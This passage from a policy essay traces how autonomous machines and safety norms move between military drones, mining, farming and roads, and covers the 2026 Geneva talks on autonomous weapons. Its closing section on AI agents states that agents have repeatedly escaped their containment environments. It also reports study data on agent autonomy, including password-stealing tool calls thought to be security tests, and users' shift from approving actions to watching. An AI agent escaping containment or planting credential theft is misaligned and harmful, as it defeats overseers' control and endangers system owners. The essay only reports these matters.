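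An army at peace has less to gain from an imperfect drone. No enemy is exposing its drones' faults by jamming them every day, and its training flights destroy no enemy tanks to make up for crashes. An accident may kill its own soldiers or people living nearby. The army can wait a year for a better version without anyone dying for lack of the drone. In Ukraine, a year's delay would leave soldiers doing jobs that drones could do.

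It is hard to say how much of Ukraine's speed comes from tolerance, because the war made unreliable drones worth having and also made people more willing to accept their failures. A peacetime army that loosened its safety rules would still not face jamming, daily losses or urgent demand from the front. It could, however, copy Ukraine's willingness to lose cheap machines without accepting any more deaths.

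## Whether the technology passes from one sector to another

Ukraine's drones improved quickly in combat, but the proving-ground view includes a second claim, that such gains later reach stricter sectors. If so, much of the technology in robotaxis and highway trucks should have come from sectors where people accepted more harm. Engineers, companies and parts have moved between sectors, but most of the documented movement was from public roads and ordinary electronics to armies, mines and oilfields. The best-known movement in the other direction began with a military contest in an empty desert.

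### The DARPA contests

In its defence act for the 2001 fiscal year, Congress set a goal of making a third of the armed forces' ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. To speed up the work, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, offered $1 million for the fastest driverless vehicle to cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert in under ten hours. Fifteen vehicles set off on March 13, 2004, and the best got about seven miles. One hit a fence, and another went into reverse when it encountered sagebrush.

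DARPA doubled the prize and tried again in October 2005. Five of the 23 starters completed the 132-mile course, and Stanford University's car, Stanley, won in just under seven hours. DARPA (2006) told Congress that it had picked the route most like the conditions American forces faced overseas. The prize money came from a budget line that also paid for the Army's future combat vehicles.

The third contest, in 2007, took place in a mock city on a former air base in California. DARPA presented it as a set of simulated military supply missions (DARPA, 2006), but the vehicles had to obey California's driving rules and share the streets with human drivers. Six of the 11 finalists finished, and a team led by Carnegie Mellon University won.

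The aim and the prize money were military, which fits Ruttan's account of armed forces as rich early customers. But DARPA accepted very little risk to people. Nobody rode in the 2005 vehicles, and staff followed each one in a pickup truck with a radio switch that could stop it. At nightfall, officials halted TerraMax, a huge truck entered by the military manufacturer Oshkosh, to protect the crew following it, and the truck finished the next day. The contest was more like a mine than a battlefield, because the machines could fail badly without hurting anyone.

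Civilian companies also did much of the work. Teams could not charge their costs to government contracts, so they looked for sponsors. Stanley was an ordinary Volkswagen Touareg, whose throttle and brakes already accepted electronic commands. Volkswagen researchers led the group that adapted it. General Motors sponsored Carnegie Mellon's team.

### From the desert to the robotaxi

Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, started Google's self-driving car project in 2009. Chris Urmson, the technical director of Carnegie Mellon's winning team in 2007, joined the project and later led it. The project became Waymo, and Urmson went on to co-found Aurora, the driverless-truck company.

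A sensor passed between sectors in the same way. Team DAD, a small entrant in the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, had built a spinning lidar with 64 lasers that could see all the way round the vehicle, and was looking for military customers. The team's company, Velodyne, sold the sensor to most of the teams that finished the 2007 Urban Challenge, and Google put it on its early self-driving cars.

These are real transfers from a military programme to public roads, but the technology was far from mature when it moved. The distances in DARPA's results for the 2005 race add up to only about 1,100 miles for all 23 vehicles. In a chapter of Williams and Scharre's *Autonomous Systems*, a NATO volume, James Anderson and John Matsumura of RAND write that the contests markedly sped up progress and that private companies then advanced the technology. Google's cars had driven more than 800,000 miles by themselves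 when the chapter was written, and Waymo now covers several times that distance every week.

DARPA's second contest cost about $9.8 million, including the prize. Halder cites an estimate that companies and investors put $80 billion into self-driving vehicles between 2015 and 2017, roughly 8,000 times as much.

The contests therefore support only part of the proving-ground view. They brought engineers together to meet a military demand and showed that the task was possible. Ding and Dafoe accept that military demand can help in this way at the start of a technology. Engineers then taught the cars to drive among people on public roads, under the strictest rules of the four sectors. Without the contests this might have happened later, but nobody can say by how much. Ten years after the first race, DARPA (2014) acknowledged that the contests' effects were not easy to quantify.

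The armed forces got less from the contests than Congress had hoped. Oshkosh moved some of TerraMax's technology into an Army supply truck, which it demonstrated in January 2006. Torc Robotics, one of the companies that finished the 2007 contest, kept working on vehicles for the Marine Corps. But the armed forces came nowhere near making a third of their combat vehicles unmanned by 2015.

### Highway trucks in the Army and the oilfield

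In 2022, Kodiak, which had been automating highway trucks, was one of the companies the Army hired to develop self-driving off-road vehicles. Its contract was worth $49.9 million. Don Burnette, who had worked on early self-driving projects, founded the company in 2018, and it made its first autonomous delivery a year later with a safety driver at the wheel. Burnette told FreightWaves that the technology "was developed for over-the-road trucking" (*Kodiak Robotics gets $49.9M Army contract for off-road autonomy*).

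Kodiak AI's *Dual-Use Tech Accelerates Military Autonomy Deployment* describes how engineers adapted the company's software to off-road driving. They drove the new roads by hand to map them, then taught the software what to treat as lane lines where none were painted. By the company's account, the software was driving the route in simulation within a week. It also says it used what it learned from more than 500,000 commercial miles to improve the system it was building for the military.

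Kodiak also says that off-road driving improved its highway system by exposing its trucks to dust, rocks and other small obstacles, according to Adler's *Kodiak Robotics makes autonomous pickup for military*. The evidence for both claims comes from Kodiak, which sells to both customers and has not published a before-and-after comparison. Even if the claims are right, the Army's tolerance for harm had little to do with the benefits, since Kodiak planned to use safety drivers in the first phase of the Army work too.

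In 2024 Kodiak took people out of the cab for the first time, in trucks that carry sand to oil and gas wells in the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico. Its customer, Atlas Energy Solutions, uses private dirt roads where traffic is light and speeds average less than 20 mph. Burnette, in *Kodiak AI and Atlas*, calls the roads "an ideal sandbox" and says Kodiak got its experience of dirt roads from its work for the Defense Department. So some of the technology passed from the military to a civilian business, though one on a closed site.

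Kodiak AI's *Form 8-K* (2026), an investor filing, reports 35 driverless trucks at the end of June and more than 40,000 hours of paid driverless work. The company has also reached the second phase of a Defense Department trial of autonomous delivery, a use close to what DARPA had in mind in 2004.

Kodiak plans to start driverless long-haul service between Dallas and Houston, according to WBAP's *Kodiak Picks Dallas-Houston For Driverless Long-Haul Launch* (2026). The launch will test Halder's proposed route from closed sites to public roads. Kodiak's highway trucks will use the same core system as its oilfield trucks, but the company is building a separate safety case for them. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026) reports that the company estimated 93% of the claims and evidence in that case were complete at the end of August, up from 84% in February. At that pace the rest would take until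 about late January, although the company was aiming for the end of 2026. On December 1, *Inside Kodiak AI’s push toward driverless long-haul freight* (Fisher, 2026) still described the highway debut as approaching.

### From self-driving cars to quarries

Anthony Levandowski entered a self-balancing motorcycle in the first two DARPA contests, then worked on Google's self-driving cars and later faced criminal charges over trade secrets from his time there. His current company, Pronto, automates dump trucks in quarries. The building materials company Heidelberg Materials (2024) describes a successful pilot at its Lake Bridgeport quarry in Texas in 2023. The two companies later agreed to automate more than 100 trucks worldwide, according to FreightWaves' *From a road to perdition to an autonomous path of redemption*.

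Pronto fits its system to trucks that a quarry already owns, which helps small sites that cannot afford to replace a fleet. At Lake Bridgeport it runs Caterpillar and Komatsu models together. Equipment World's *Self-Driving Cat, Komatsu Dump Trucks Haul 2M Tons at Heidelberg Quarry* (2026) reports that the trucks there had hauled 2 million tons by the middle of 2026. In July Pronto signed a memorandum with the Japanese manufacturer Hitachi Construction Machinery, but Skillings (2026) notes that the partners had named no mine and announced no joint product.

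Halder had worked in defence and heavy equipment as well as self-driving cars, and calls the 2017 move to heavy industry a return to "off-road roots". Applied Intuition, which began by selling simulation software to developers of self-driving cars, worked on the same Army project as Kodiak. In April 2026 Applied Intuition announced driverless haulage for Heidelberg's quarries in Australia (Applied Intuition, 2026).

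Engineers made these moves because public roads were difficult and a closed site could earn money sooner. None of them needed a site where injuring people was acceptable. The moves also came too late to explain how autonomous haulage began, since Komatsu was selling driverless trucks a year before Google started its car project.

### Chips, free software and farm drones

The movement of technology into the war in Ukraine is easier to document, because investigators can take apart crashed drones. Ukrainian military intelligence found an Nvidia Jetson Orin processor on a Chinese-made minicomputer inside Russia's V2U drone, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s V2U drone uses AI for autonomous strikes in Ukraine’s Sumy Oblast*. Nvidia sells that line of small computers for robots, cameras and other machines that process images on the spot. Bondar found that American companies supplied about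 69% of the memory and 57% of the processors among the AI-related parts recovered from Russian drones. China supplied less than 9% of those parts overall, even though it dominates the market for small drones.

Software passes between sectors even more easily than chips. Most of the programs that steer Ukrainian drones over the last stretch of flight are based on free open-source models, according to Breaking Defense. Ukrainian engineers skipped the expensive early stages of development and retrained the models on classified battle footage, often for one section of the front and one type of drone. CSIS reports that they then put the software on compact modules that plug into many kinds of drone. Bondar reports that Russia also adapts open models, including the American Llama and the Chinese Qwen, for government and military uses.

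Soldiers have reportedly also turned crop-spraying drones into bombers. This transfer from farming to war is weaker evidence about autonomy than the chips are. Armies want sprayers because they are cheap and can lift heavy loads. A sprayer needs satellite positioning to follow a planned route over a field, and jamming disrupts that, so a soldier normally has to fly it.

KSE Institute (2025), a research centre at the Kyiv School of Economics, finds that Ukraine has moved since 2022 from commercial components to its own military-grade communications, navigation and autonomy, because jamming defeated ordinary systems. The wartime improvements suit conditions that few civilian customers face.

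### What has come out of the war

There are few documented cases of technology from this war passing into civilian products. The closest is mine clearance, where AI helps analyse data and ground robots do some of the dangerous work, according to CSIS. This could help farmers get their fields back, but it repairs war damage and has little to do with tractors or robotaxis elsewhere.

The shortage of examples is only weak evidence that civilians have learned nothing from the war. Fifteen years passed between Stanley's win and Waymo's driverless public service in Phoenix, so technology from a war that escalated in 2022 may not have had time to transfer. Secrecy also slows transfer, because the battle footage that makes Ukrainian software good is classified. Navigation without satellite signals seems the technology most likely to transfer, because survey drones and tractors could use it wherever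 satellite reception fails, and its use doesn't depend on anyone's tolerance for harm.

| What moved | From | To | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers and driving software | Military contests on closed courses | Google's self-driving cars | 2004–2009 |
| Spinning lidar | Military contests | Self-driving cars | From 2005 |
| TerraMax technology | Military contests | Army supply truck | 2006 |
| Halder's experience | Self-driving cars | Mines and building sites | 2017 |
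| Kodiak's driving software | Highway trucks with safety drivers | Army off-road vehicles | 2022 |
| Levandowski's experience | Google's self-driving cars | Quarry trucks | Pilot in 2023 |
| Kodiak's software and dirt-road experience | Highways and Army work | Oilfield trucks on private roads | 2024 |
| Experience of running trucks with nobody aboard | Oilfield | Highways | Planned for the end of 2026 |
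| Nvidia computers | Commercial electronics | Russian attack drones | By 2025 |
| Image-recognition software | Free open-source models | Ukrainian drones | By early 2025 |
| Crop-spraying drones (reported) | Farms | Bombers | Since 2022 |
| Mine-clearing software and robots | War in Ukraine | Clearing mined land | Since 2022 |

Half of the twelve transfers went from roads, farms or ordinary electronics to an army or a closed site. Technology has so far reached public roads only from the contests, though the oilfield may be the next source. The count is rough, because companies advertise the transfers that make them look good. Still, none of the cases shows a machine that matured by injuring people in one sector and then moved to a stricter one.

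This fits the civilian-market view best, at least for parts and software. The closed-site view better explains where companies first removed the driver, since Kodiak did so on private roads after years of highway work with a driver aboard.

### What does not transfer

A chip works the same way in a robot vacuum cleaner and an attack drone. Evidence that a machine is safe is much harder to transfer between sectors, because it comes from particular surroundings. DARPA reported in 2006 that the race had conclusively shown that vehicles could cross rugged ground at useful speeds. It warned, however, that operating safely in all environments "remains a challenge", since future missions would put the vehicles close to people in cities.

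Kodiak's oilfield record is weak evidence that its trucks would be safe on highways. In 40,000 hours at an average of less than 20 mph, they drove less than 800,000 miles. Even if they had injured nobody in that distance, the 3/*n* rule would show only that their injury rate was probably below about 3.8 per million miles, a limit nearly five times the rate of reported injuries on American roads in 2013. The oilfield roads also have little traffic apart from what Burnette calls "the occasional cow", so the trucks have had few chances to hit anyone. A mistake on a highway would do more damage, because a truck at 65 mph has more than ten times the kinetic energy it has at 20 mph.

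The public roads nearby are dangerous as well. Burnette cites state figures showing that the Permian Basin had 7% of Texas's road deaths in 2021 but less than 2% of its population. Atlas plans to have 100 driverless trucks by the middle of 2027, and some should begin driving on public highways early that year, where they will meet far more people than they did on the lease roads (Knutsson, 2026, *100 Kodiak driverless trucks are headed for public roads*).

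Other things learned on the lease roads should carry over quite well. A sensor that survives months of dust and vibration will probably survive a motorway, and a company that has run trucks without drivers knows how to maintain them and what to do when one breaks down. But these lessons do not show how a truck responds to a motorist who cuts in or a worker who steps out from behind a cone. Monarch's tractor trial did not test responses to people either, because there were no workers in its fields.

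Combat experience is even less applicable to roads and farms, because an attack drone and a car must respond to uncertainty in opposite ways.

Suppose a car's software estimates a probability *p* that the shape ahead is a person. The car should brake if *p* times the harm of hitting someone is greater than (1 − *p*) times the harm of a needless stop. If hitting a person is 10,000 times as bad as stopping for nothing, the car should brake whenever *p* is above about 0.01%. For an attack drone, *p* is the probability that a shape is an enemy vehicle. If its army counts hitting the wrong vehicle and missing a chance to hit the right one as equally bad, the drone should attack whenever *p* is above 50%. If the army counts hitting the wrong vehicle as 99 times as bad, the threshold rises to 99%.

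Engineers could move recognition software from one machine to another and keep most of the code, but they would have to choose a new threshold. The commercial computers in the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia would also suit a delivery robot, but the robot would need a very different threshold.

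## Whether rules about acceptable harm pass from one sector to another

How sure a machine must be before it acts depends partly on norms, and on the proving-ground view, habits formed in permissive sectors influence how sure it must be elsewhere. Written safety rules, habits of supervision (such as how many machines one person watches) and acceptance of deaths could all spread between sectors. Written rules leave a paper trail, and the clearest trail begins in the mines of Western Australia.

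### From Western Australia to other mining states

Western Australia approved its code of practice for autonomous mining in September 2015, after 18 months of work. Canadian Mining Journal's *Western Australia launches code for autonomous mining systems* links the code to the 2014 collision at BHP's Jimblebar mine, in which a driverless truck injured a water-cart driver. But the drafting must have begun around March 2014, five months before that collision. The Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Autonomous safety code a world first* (2015) instead attributes the code to a gap in the state's mine-safety law, which did not specifically cover autonomous systems.

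In September 2014 the drafters also held a joint workshop with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) committee that was preparing ISO 17757, a safety standard for autonomous earth-moving machines. The aim was to keep the two documents consistent.

Other Australian states then borrowed from both. According to Mine's *Autonomous mining*, a trade-magazine feature, they built on Western Australia's standards. The NSW Resources Regulator's guideline, *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant* (2020), lists the Western Australian code first among its further guidance and takes five definitions from ISO 17757. Queensland issued a guidance note for coal mines in January 2022. Its scope, as reported in Australia's Mining Monthly's *Qld regulator gives automation guidance*, matches the Western Australian wording almost exactly, including the phrase "drills and dozers". But Queensland added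 underground coal mines, which Western Australia had left out.

The rules did not loosen as they spread. Western Australia asks whether the autonomous operation is at least as safe as a crewed one. New South Wales warns that driverless machines protect some workers but expose others to new dangers, and it accepts no resulting increase in risk to workers, whatever the reason for automating.

The difference between Western Australia's test and the New South Wales wording could decide whether a mine may automate. Suppose a mine has 100 truck drivers, each with a 1 in 10,000 risk of death a year, and 50 ground workers with half that risk. Expected deaths are 0.0125 a year. If driverless trucks remove the drivers but double the risk to each ground worker, expected deaths fall by 60%, to 0.005 a year. The change would probably pass Western Australia's test, but the New South Wales wording could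 rule it out because each ground worker is in more danger.

Regulators also enforce similar rules in different ways. Western Australia expects an existing mine that introduces driverless machines to submit an addition to its safety plan. *Regulatory considerations for automation* (Burns, 2022) describes a mine regulator that neither requires notice of autonomous equipment nor approves it, but will prohibit it if there is concern for workers.

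Norms can slip inside a single mine without influence from another sector. The New South Wales guideline warns that managers will be tempted to use the machines more widely without assessing the new risks, and that existing controls will weaken as a result.

### A farm code modelled on the mining code

In 2021 Grain Producers Australia and two other industry bodies published a code of practice for autonomous farm machinery. Australia had almost no rules for such machines at the time, according to an economist quoted in Harper Adams University's *Code of Practice for autonomous crop equipment planned* (2020). Grain Producers Australia's *Agricultural Mobile Field Machinery with Autonomous Functions in Australia* (2021) credits the mining code by name. The organisation's chair, Andrew Weidemann, said Western Australia had provided "a design template", according to Farmonline's *Autonomous machines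 get new code of practice*.

The first eight chapters of the two codes cover the same subjects in the same order, and each code has seven appendices. The central safety test is worded nearly the same in both.

The farm code still has traces of the mining code. Its outline lists maintenance as Chapter 9 and emergencies as Chapter 10, as in the mining code, although a new chapter on moving machines between fields has made them Chapters 10 and 11. Its list of hazards includes collisions with "windrows", which are banks of earth beside a mine road but rows of cut hay on a farm. The list also includes failing to turn a virtual intersection into a real one on the ground, the mistake behind the collision at Jimblebar that injured a mine worker.

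Rohan Rainbow, who led the drafting of the farm code, gave another example, fire on driverless machines. Mining companies had begun to worry about it because no driver is there to smell the smoke. Under the code, farmers should plan for it.

The drafters changed other parts to suit farms.

| Subject | Mining code (2015) | Farm code (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | State regulator, mine operators and manufacturers | Industry bodies, with the state's support |
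| Safety test | At least as safe as a crewed operation | At least as safe as a crewed operation |
| Safety plan | Goes to the state department | Stays on the farm |
| Machine that fails to stop on command | Operator reports it to the regulator | Farmer reports it to the dealer, who tells the manufacturer, and to the regulator if general safety law requires it |
| People on foot in the list of hazards | Pedestrians | Farm visitors and the general public |

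The farm code keeps the miners' safety test but drops much of the state supervision behind it. In Lyon's *Autonomous ag machinery code of practice takes shape* (2020), Weidemann called it "essentially a voluntary code". Rainbow described it as an industry-developed substitute for regulation. Grain Producers Australia asked Western Australia to endorse it formally, which would have given it more legal weight. More than four years later, Dempster's *Growers Lead the Way in New Farm Automation Survey* (2025) still described it as the organisation's own code.

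The code was meant to make farmers careful and to encourage them to buy driverless machines. Weidemann expected a clear standard to attract investment and speed up adoption. Borrowed rules can serve both aims, since a farmer who knows what precautions to take may be more willing to use the machine.

The safety test also shows that a sector can borrow a rule without borrowing the tolerance for deaths that came with it. The test compares a machine with the crewed operation it replaces, so the limit depends on how dangerous that operation already is. The American death rate is about one and a half times as high in farming as in mining. If the gap is similar in Australia, the wording that farmers took from miners would allow a death rate about one and a half times as high on a driverless farm as in a driverless mine.

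### Rules that cover several sectors

British farms may also borrow from the draft Australian code. In December 2020 about 50 people met online to discuss whether it could be adapted for them. Several wanted separate rules for large machines and small robots, because a malfunctioning large machine could do much more harm in the crowded British countryside. Kit Franklin, an engineer at Harper Adams, urged farmers to act before people who did not understand farming imposed rules on them.

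BSI, Britain's national standards body, published its own farm code, BS 8646, in 2023. Academics from Harper Adams University helped to write it, according to the university's *Academic specialists feed into new code of practice for autonomous vehicles* (2023). BSI's *Use of autonomous mobile machinery in agriculture and horticulture* (2023) warns that the machines can be hazardous "especially when integrated with staffed farm operations". The Western Australian code has a similar warning about combining driverless machines with "a manned mining operation". The resemblance suggests, but does not prove, that the two codes are linked.

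California has considered adapting its staged permits for driverless cars to tractors. Such permits would be stricter than the rules in other states but looser than California's present rule, because they would give manufacturers a route to using full-size driverless tractors near workers.

Many of these rules are based on the same international standards. Of the 13 standards listed in the Western Australian mining code, six also appear in the Australian farm code. Those six cover general matters such as risk assessment, electrical safety and the design of reliable control systems. The farm drafters replaced most of the others, such as the standards for earth-moving machines, with standards for tractors and farm machinery. The sectors therefore share mostly a method for finding and reducing risks, which does not specify how much harm is acceptable.

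The European Union's new machinery regulation, adopted in 2023 and due to apply from January 2027, sets a single legal requirement for autonomous mobile machines across many workplaces. A supervisor must be able to receive information from the machine remotely and to stop it. The supervisor may restart it remotely only with a direct or indirect view of its work area, which seems to allow cameras. The regulation does not cover weapons, so the requirement will not extend to war.

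### How many machines one person watches

There appears to be no public case of a regulator relaxing supervision in one sector because of a staffing ratio in another. In some mines, one controller looks after about 25 trucks, while in an orchard one person supervises up to eight GUSS sprayers. If habits of supervision spread easily, a sprayer company might point to the mines and ask to run 25 sprayers per person.

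Such a comparison would be misleading anyway, because the right ratio depends on how often machines need help and how long they can wait for it. The share of a supervisor's time taken up by calls is:

workload = number of machines × calls per machine per hour × minutes per call ÷ 60

Suppose each machine needs help once every two hours and each call takes two minutes. A person overseeing 25 machines is then busy 42% of the time, and one overseeing eight is busy 13% of the time. If the calls come at random, roughly four in ten of the first person's calls arrive during another call, compared with about one in eight of the second's. A haul truck stopped on a closed road can wait a few minutes for help, but a robotaxi stopped on a freeway cannot safely do so, and a drone closing on a target may have only seconds.

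Pressure for looser supervision can also come from within a sector. Harper Adams economist James Lowenberg-DeBoer calculated that a rule requiring somebody on site could keep small and medium-sized British farms from using autonomous machines because of the labour cost. This would give British farmers a reason to want remote supervision that doesn't depend on its use in mining.

Manufacturers have tried to use one sector's record to loosen rules in another. American equipment makers cited the mining trucks' record in their campaign against California's tractor rule, but the rule remains in force.

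### What other armies have copied from Ukraine

The best evidence that battlefield norms spread shows them passing from one army to another. In July 2025 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the armed forces to treat small drones as consumable supplies, like ammunition, rather than durable property, and let more junior commanders buy them. The order cited the role of drones in the war in Ukraine. It made American forces more willing to lose equipment, as Ukrainian units are, but did not tell them to accept more civilian deaths or to let software choose targets.

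Anti-personnel landmines are a more troubling case. They explode when someone steps on them, so they kill without anyone choosing the victim. An international treaty has banned them since the late 1990s because they kill so many civilians, often long after a war. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the treaty, and their withdrawals took effect by February 2026. All five were at peace and cited the threat from Russia, which never joined the treaty.

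These governments loosened a rule about civilian harm because Russia's war in Ukraine had revealed the danger from Russia. This is much closer to what the proving-ground view predicts, although they acted more from fear of a particular enemy than from familiarity with Ukrainian practice. The change also happened within the military sector.

Predictions go well beyond this record. The guest essay about Ukrainian drone units, for example, said that the war would damage standards abroad, but there is no public evidence that a foreign army has dropped human approval of targets because Ukraine or Russia did so. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that activists at a UN conference in November 2026 said drones able to strike by themselves had appeared in a few conflict zones but were not yet widely used.

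### Armed groups and police

Armed groups dropped explosives from small drones before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Islamic State used adapted commercial drones in the battle for Mosul, Iraq, in 2016 and 2017, and a Mexican cartel attacked police with explosive drones in 2021. The war in Ukraine may since have improved such groups' skills. In 2025 the press reported that Ukrainian and Mexican authorities were investigating whether cartel members had joined Ukraine's foreign volunteers to learn to fly attack drones.

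If this happened, it would be a dangerous transfer of knowledge. But it would provide little evidence about norms, because a cartel that already bombs villages has no rule on civilian harm to loosen. People also appear to have flown the drones in all these cases.

Police forces are a better test because they have strict rules on deadly force. In 2016 Dallas police used a remote-controlled robot carrying an explosive to kill a gunman who had killed five officers. In November 2022 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted to let police use robots this way in extreme cases, then reversed the decision a week later after a public outcry. The Dallas killing came years before Ukraine's drone war. A person controlled the robot in Dallas, and a person would have controlled the robots in San Francisco.

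The San Francisco vote shows that a deadly practice can come close to becoming official policy in civilian life, and that elected officials may retreat quickly when the people at risk are their own voters. As of late 2026, there appears to be no documented case of a police force citing Ukraine to justify a machine that uses deadly force without human approval.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

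Diplomats have spent more than ten years discussing a common limit on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The treaty, which has 128 member countries, restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary devices and blinding lasers. Its review conference in Geneva in November 2026 was the best chance so far to begin negotiating binding rules. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations.

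Most governments wanted to start negotiating. On October 22 a group of 50 countries, including France, Germany, Brazil and Ireland, called for a firm mandate. Ireland's group proposed 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft by the end of the year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. Russia, the United States and Israel opposed a timetable. Britain did not support Ireland's statement.

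During the conference the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries in favour of a binding agreement. Jurist, a legal news service, describes them as "supporting or open to" negotiating one, so some may not have been firmly in favour. Seven countries, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, led the campaign for a treaty.

Of the opponents, the United States preferred voluntary norms and wanted each country to control its own weapons under existing law, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons and also raised procedural objections. Supporters of a treaty replied that nobody had written those laws with automated targeting in mind.

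Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text weakened over the final days. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the sequence of drafts is more informative than the commentary:

- Early in the week a clear majority supported negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028.
- By Thursday evening "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol".
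- On Friday afternoon the text proposed a "framework protocol" that would mostly set out existing law.
- At about 2 a.m. on Saturday it proposed to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By 3:30 a.m. both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had gone, after Russia reportedly objected to them.

The final text calls for countries to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". A group of government experts will work on it in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide only at the end whether it should be binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Both assessments can be right, since the experts have a formal drafting task but no assurance that the draft will be binding.

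### How consensus favours the few

Under the CCW's consensus rule, a single objection can stop a decision. A two-thirds vote would have required 86 of the 128 members. Supporters would have had more than that if the count of 98 is right and nearly all of those countries belong to the treaty.

Requiring every country to accept makes agreement difficult even when almost all are willing. If each of the 128 countries were 99% likely to accept a proposal and decided independently, the chance that all would accept would be 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28%. In reality refusals are not random, because the countries with the most advanced weapons have the most to lose from a limit and know that the rest want an agreement.

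Each time the objectors refuse a draft, the majority must therefore either weaken it or end up with no agreement. Countries that are content with that outcome can wait, so the text moves towards whatever they will accept. The same rule will apply to the experts' work, so Russia or the United States will be able to block a binding text again in 2028.

Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), again citing the Guardian, says the CCW has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. Its members did agree in 2003 on rules for clearing unexploded munitions. They also banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them widely. Consensus can therefore produce a strict limit when no major power depends on the weapon, but autonomous drones are already too useful for that.

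The consensus rule does have an advantage for the majority, because any supporter of strict limits can block a text that weakens existing law. Some of the Geneva drafts would mainly have restated that law, and a careless restatement could have lowered the standard.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could leave the CCW and negotiate elsewhere, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997. The landmine treaty was finished within about a year, but Russia, China and the United States never joined, and five countries near Russia have now left it. An autonomous weapons treaty without the main military powers might still discourage sales and make the weapons less respectable, but it would be least likely to restrain the armies that use them most.

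Western Australia's mining regulator worked much faster because no company could veto its code. Companies helped write it, but a minister approved it, and nobody has similar authority over armies.

### Liability, victims and separate regulators

Norms on acceptable harm also stay within their sectors because legal responsibility for mistakes differs between them. The Australian farm code makes the person who mixes a pesticide and starts the driverless sprayer legally responsible for the result. A farmer who tolerated stray damage as an army does would have to answer for it in court, whereas a commander whose autonomous drone kills a bystander is difficult to prosecute.

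The people at risk also differ. Everyone on a mine road has had training, whereas children and walkers may appear on a farm, so a permissive approach carried over from mining is likely to meet resistance there. The farm code accordingly replaces "pedestrians" in its list of hazards with visitors and the general public.

Separate regulators are a third barrier. The farm code applies only in the field. On public roads, transport rules apply, and they require a person to keep the machine in full view and under control. The CCW covers armed conflicts, so even a binding protocol on autonomous weapons would not apply to ordinary policing. Separate regulation therefore limits the spread of both strict and loose rules.

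Norms could spread in four ways. Between armies, the evidence is strongest for competition, while between civilian sectors it is strongest for borrowed rules, which mostly made people more careful. Precedent has had less effect, as the failed appeal to the mining record in California suggests.

The movement of people between sectors is the hardest to judge because it may leave no written record. Researchers could look for its effects by comparing the testing and accident records of civilian companies that hire heavily from arms makers with those of companies that do not, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

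## Where AI agents have been given most freedom

Programmers often let AI agents edit and run code without approving each step, and the companies that build the agents delegate a growing share of their own research to them. Agents that deal with medical records seem to work under closer supervision. Agents gained this freedom first in software for much the same reasons that driverless trucks reached mines before cities, but they have repeatedly escaped the environments meant to contain them.

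### What agents do, by field

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, provides measurements by field. It defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or sending messages. The researchers randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of a tool, from thousands of customers who connect their own software to Claude. They also studied Claude Code, the company's coding agent, whose sessions they could follow from start to finish. Privacy limits kept them from reading the data, so they used Claude to classify it.

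Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls. Customer service, sales, finance and online shopping each made up no more than a few per cent. Claude classified 73% of the calls as having a person involved in some way, and 80% as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. It tended to identify human involvement where there was none, so the true share of calls with a person involved is probably below 73%.

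Only 0.8% of the calls, about 8,000 in the sample, looked irreversible, such as emailing a customer. If they were spread evenly, a job of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one. They probably cluster in certain kinds of job, so most jobs would have a lower chance than that and a few a much higher one.

The study exaggerates software's share of the jobs that agents do, because it counts calls and coding jobs take many of them. For example, if a coding job takes 50 calls and an office job takes five, coding could account for half of all calls but only one job in eleven. The sample also covers only one company's models and ends in early 2026, and coding agents have kept spreading since. A later Anthropic study, of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, reports that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code,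 had more than doubled since late 2025.

Claude also scored groups of similar calls from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. The table lists some of the groups that Anthropic picked out as extreme. The last column is a judgement about each task and does not come from Anthropic's data.

| Task | Autonomy | Risk | Who mainly pays for a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking that computer systems are running | 8.0 | 1.1 | The system's owner |
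| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 | Whoever owns the money |
| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 | The people invited |
| Putting fixes into live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 | The company and its users |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 | Patients |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 | Laboratory staff |

In these examples, people gave agents the most freedom over dull jobs that could do little damage. The main exception was a group of calls that planted hidden ways to steal passwords for software. It scored 8.0 for autonomy and 6.0 for risk. Anthropic believes that many such calls were security tests. It can't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades were real.

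### From approving to watching

Claude Code asks its user to approve every action unless the user changes the setting. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages) compared with 5% for beginners. They had moved from approving each action ("in the loop") to supervising the agent and stepping in when needed ("on the loop"), like the controller who watches a fleet of haul trucks.

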